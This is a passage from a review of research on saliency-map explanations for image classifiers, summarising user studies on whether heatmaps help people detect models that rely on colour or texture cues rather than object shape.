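A more informative explanation would assign importance to properties as well as places. Stammer and colleagues built a second model that lists each object's shape, size, material and colour, then classifies the scene from that list. They applied integrated gradients to the list, so the explanation could show that the model relied on the cube being grey. When they trained this model to follow the correct rules, its accuracy on the three-class test rose from 81.7% to 91.3%. In a separate run, they trained it only to avoid using grey, and accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%.

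Like the attribute maps for landscapes, this method depends on properties that the researchers chose in advance. If they left out coat pattern, the method could not reveal that a model relies on it.

### What readers notice

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues tested how heatmaps affect people's ideas about a classifier. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a CNN would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, the participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results: six where it had found the animal, three where it had missed it and three where it had wrongly reported one. Half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of these examples, and half saw the network's scores, so some saw both and some saw neither.

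People who saw saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (p = 0.045), but they were no more confident. The scores had no significant effect.

The participants also listed two or three features they thought the network used. The researchers sorted these into features that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, and general attributes, such as colour, background and image quality. Features a map could highlight made up 83.9% of those named by people who saw maps, against 54.6% for people who didn't. For horses, people with maps named the legs, outline, tail and belly much more often than people without them, and colour and background less often.

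The researchers counted the animal's fur among the features a map could highlight, so these figures do not show that maps drew people's attention from texture to shape. The shift towards outlines may also depend on the method. The researchers chose LRP partly because its maps highlight contours, which most participants in the pilot studies preferred. Nobody had planted a cue, so they couldn't say whether the legs or the colour was the better answer.

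*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2023) found that how a saliency map was displayed affected whether people thought it was aligned with an object.

In a test with a planted cue, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were warned about possible spurious cues. Along with the classifier's predictions, participants saw a SmoothGrad map, a list of influential training images, or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example pictures. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median answers.

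| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People shown SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, so the maps may have made them more cautious. But their median rating for the spurious model was 3, which is neutral, and the warning did not lower it. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV tended to reject the spurious model. These medians are coarse. The warned control group rated the spurious model higher than the normal one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

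### Colour and shape on the same object

The user study most relevant to texture-reliant models, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), planted two cues on the object itself. The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of eight blocks, which differed mainly in the position of their legs. The planted cues were the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks, which were also related to the label in training. The researchers then changed one property at a time to see what the model used. Moving the legs changed 41.7% of its predictions, changing the colour 7.1%, and changing the block shape 3.9%. Changing the background altered 2.6%, but in no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant.

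The researchers recruited 240 people and gave each one of three kinds of explanation. Some saw example pictures with highlighted regions, each set representing a "concept" extracted from the network. Others saw counterfactuals, pictures that change gradually until the model's prediction changes. The rest saw a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's prediction and certainty. Everyone judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the model, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people whose responses the researchers kept.

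| Explanation | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted regions | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| Plain grid | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% |

People shown highlighted regions did worst at identifying the colour cue, and some explained why. One wrote that the animal was highlighted but the background was not, "so it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Counterfactuals helped most with colour, but they also slightly changed the background, which led some people to think it was relevant.

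Overlap between the cues can't fully explain why people did poorly with highlighted regions, because they also did poorly on the background, which occupies a different area. The concepts correlated only weakly with the model's output (0.21 to 0.34). The concepts also differ from an ordinary heatmap, which is about a single prediction. The study is therefore good evidence that people find highlighted regions ambiguous when cues overlap, but it doesn't measure how often a heatmap would mislead them.

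### User studies from 2025 and 2026

The recent studies mostly measure whether people can tell which object a map highlights or are satisfied with the map. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people named an object from a heatmap and a masked picture, and later chose the clearest map. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people said which object in a picture a map pointed to. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether a map gave enough information and whether they trusted the prediction. A map that covers a zebra could do well on all these questions even if the model used only the stripes, so the studies neither confirm nor contradict the findings about colour and shape.

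Evidence that saliency maps help people in practice is mixed. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) found that they helped less often in tasks focused on the image than in tasks focused on the AI. The AI's accuracy strongly influenced the results, while the type of explanation had surprisingly little effect. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, but the further improvement was not significant.

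Readers can also fail to act on a map when the highlighted location alone is enough to reveal a problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), clinicians saw predictions from deliberately biased models. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians' accuracy still fell substantially, and the explanations did not help them recover. A cue in the same location as the object would presumably be even harder to notice.

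### Does it help to name the suspected cue?

Defenders of heatmaps can object that these tests are unfair to a reader who already suspects a particular cue, and Adebayo and colleagues partly agree. For visible cues only, they advise the reader to choose images that contain the suspected cue and to compute the map for the class it accompanies. Their results for the tag support this advice, but the false alarms show that the reader also needs a normal model for comparison.

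The evidence for texture and colour is much weaker. Blur is the closest thing to a change of texture in their study, and the maps failed to mark it even though the researchers knew where it was. In the bird photographs, no method marked the shifted hue reliably enough to be trusted. When a map highlights a coloured digit, the model could be using either colour or shape, so suspecting one of them in advance doesn't help a reader tell which it is.

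A reader who can name the cue can usually test for it without a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues used the spurious score to identify which models relied on the blur, while the maps largely failed to show this reliance. The saliency methods did worst at finding cues that nobody had thought of, where a map would be more useful.

Methods that compare many explanations may do better. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) looked for unusual patterns across whole datasets, including patterns in how much the network's internal concepts contributed to each prediction. It detected every shortcut it studied, including rulers in photographs of skin and a change in brightness. No single method was best for all of them. Rulers were easier to find by looking for unusual concepts, and brightness was easier to find by grouping predictions that relied on similar combinations of concepts. This suggests that explanations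 can reveal a cue that has no location of its own, although the evidence comes from comparing internal concepts rather than reading one heatmap.

Software can also propose the cues to test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes hypotheses about a classifier, tests them on images and revises them based on the scores. The agent's instructions give the example of a dog classifier that prefers white dogs. A heatmap would be unlikely to reveal that preference.

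Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before relying on heatmaps, which means training a model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the planned method highlights it. When the feature is an object's colour or texture, the dry run also needs a second model that uses the object's shape. If both models' maps cover the object, the method highlights the right location but can't show whether a model uses the object's shape or its colour or texture.
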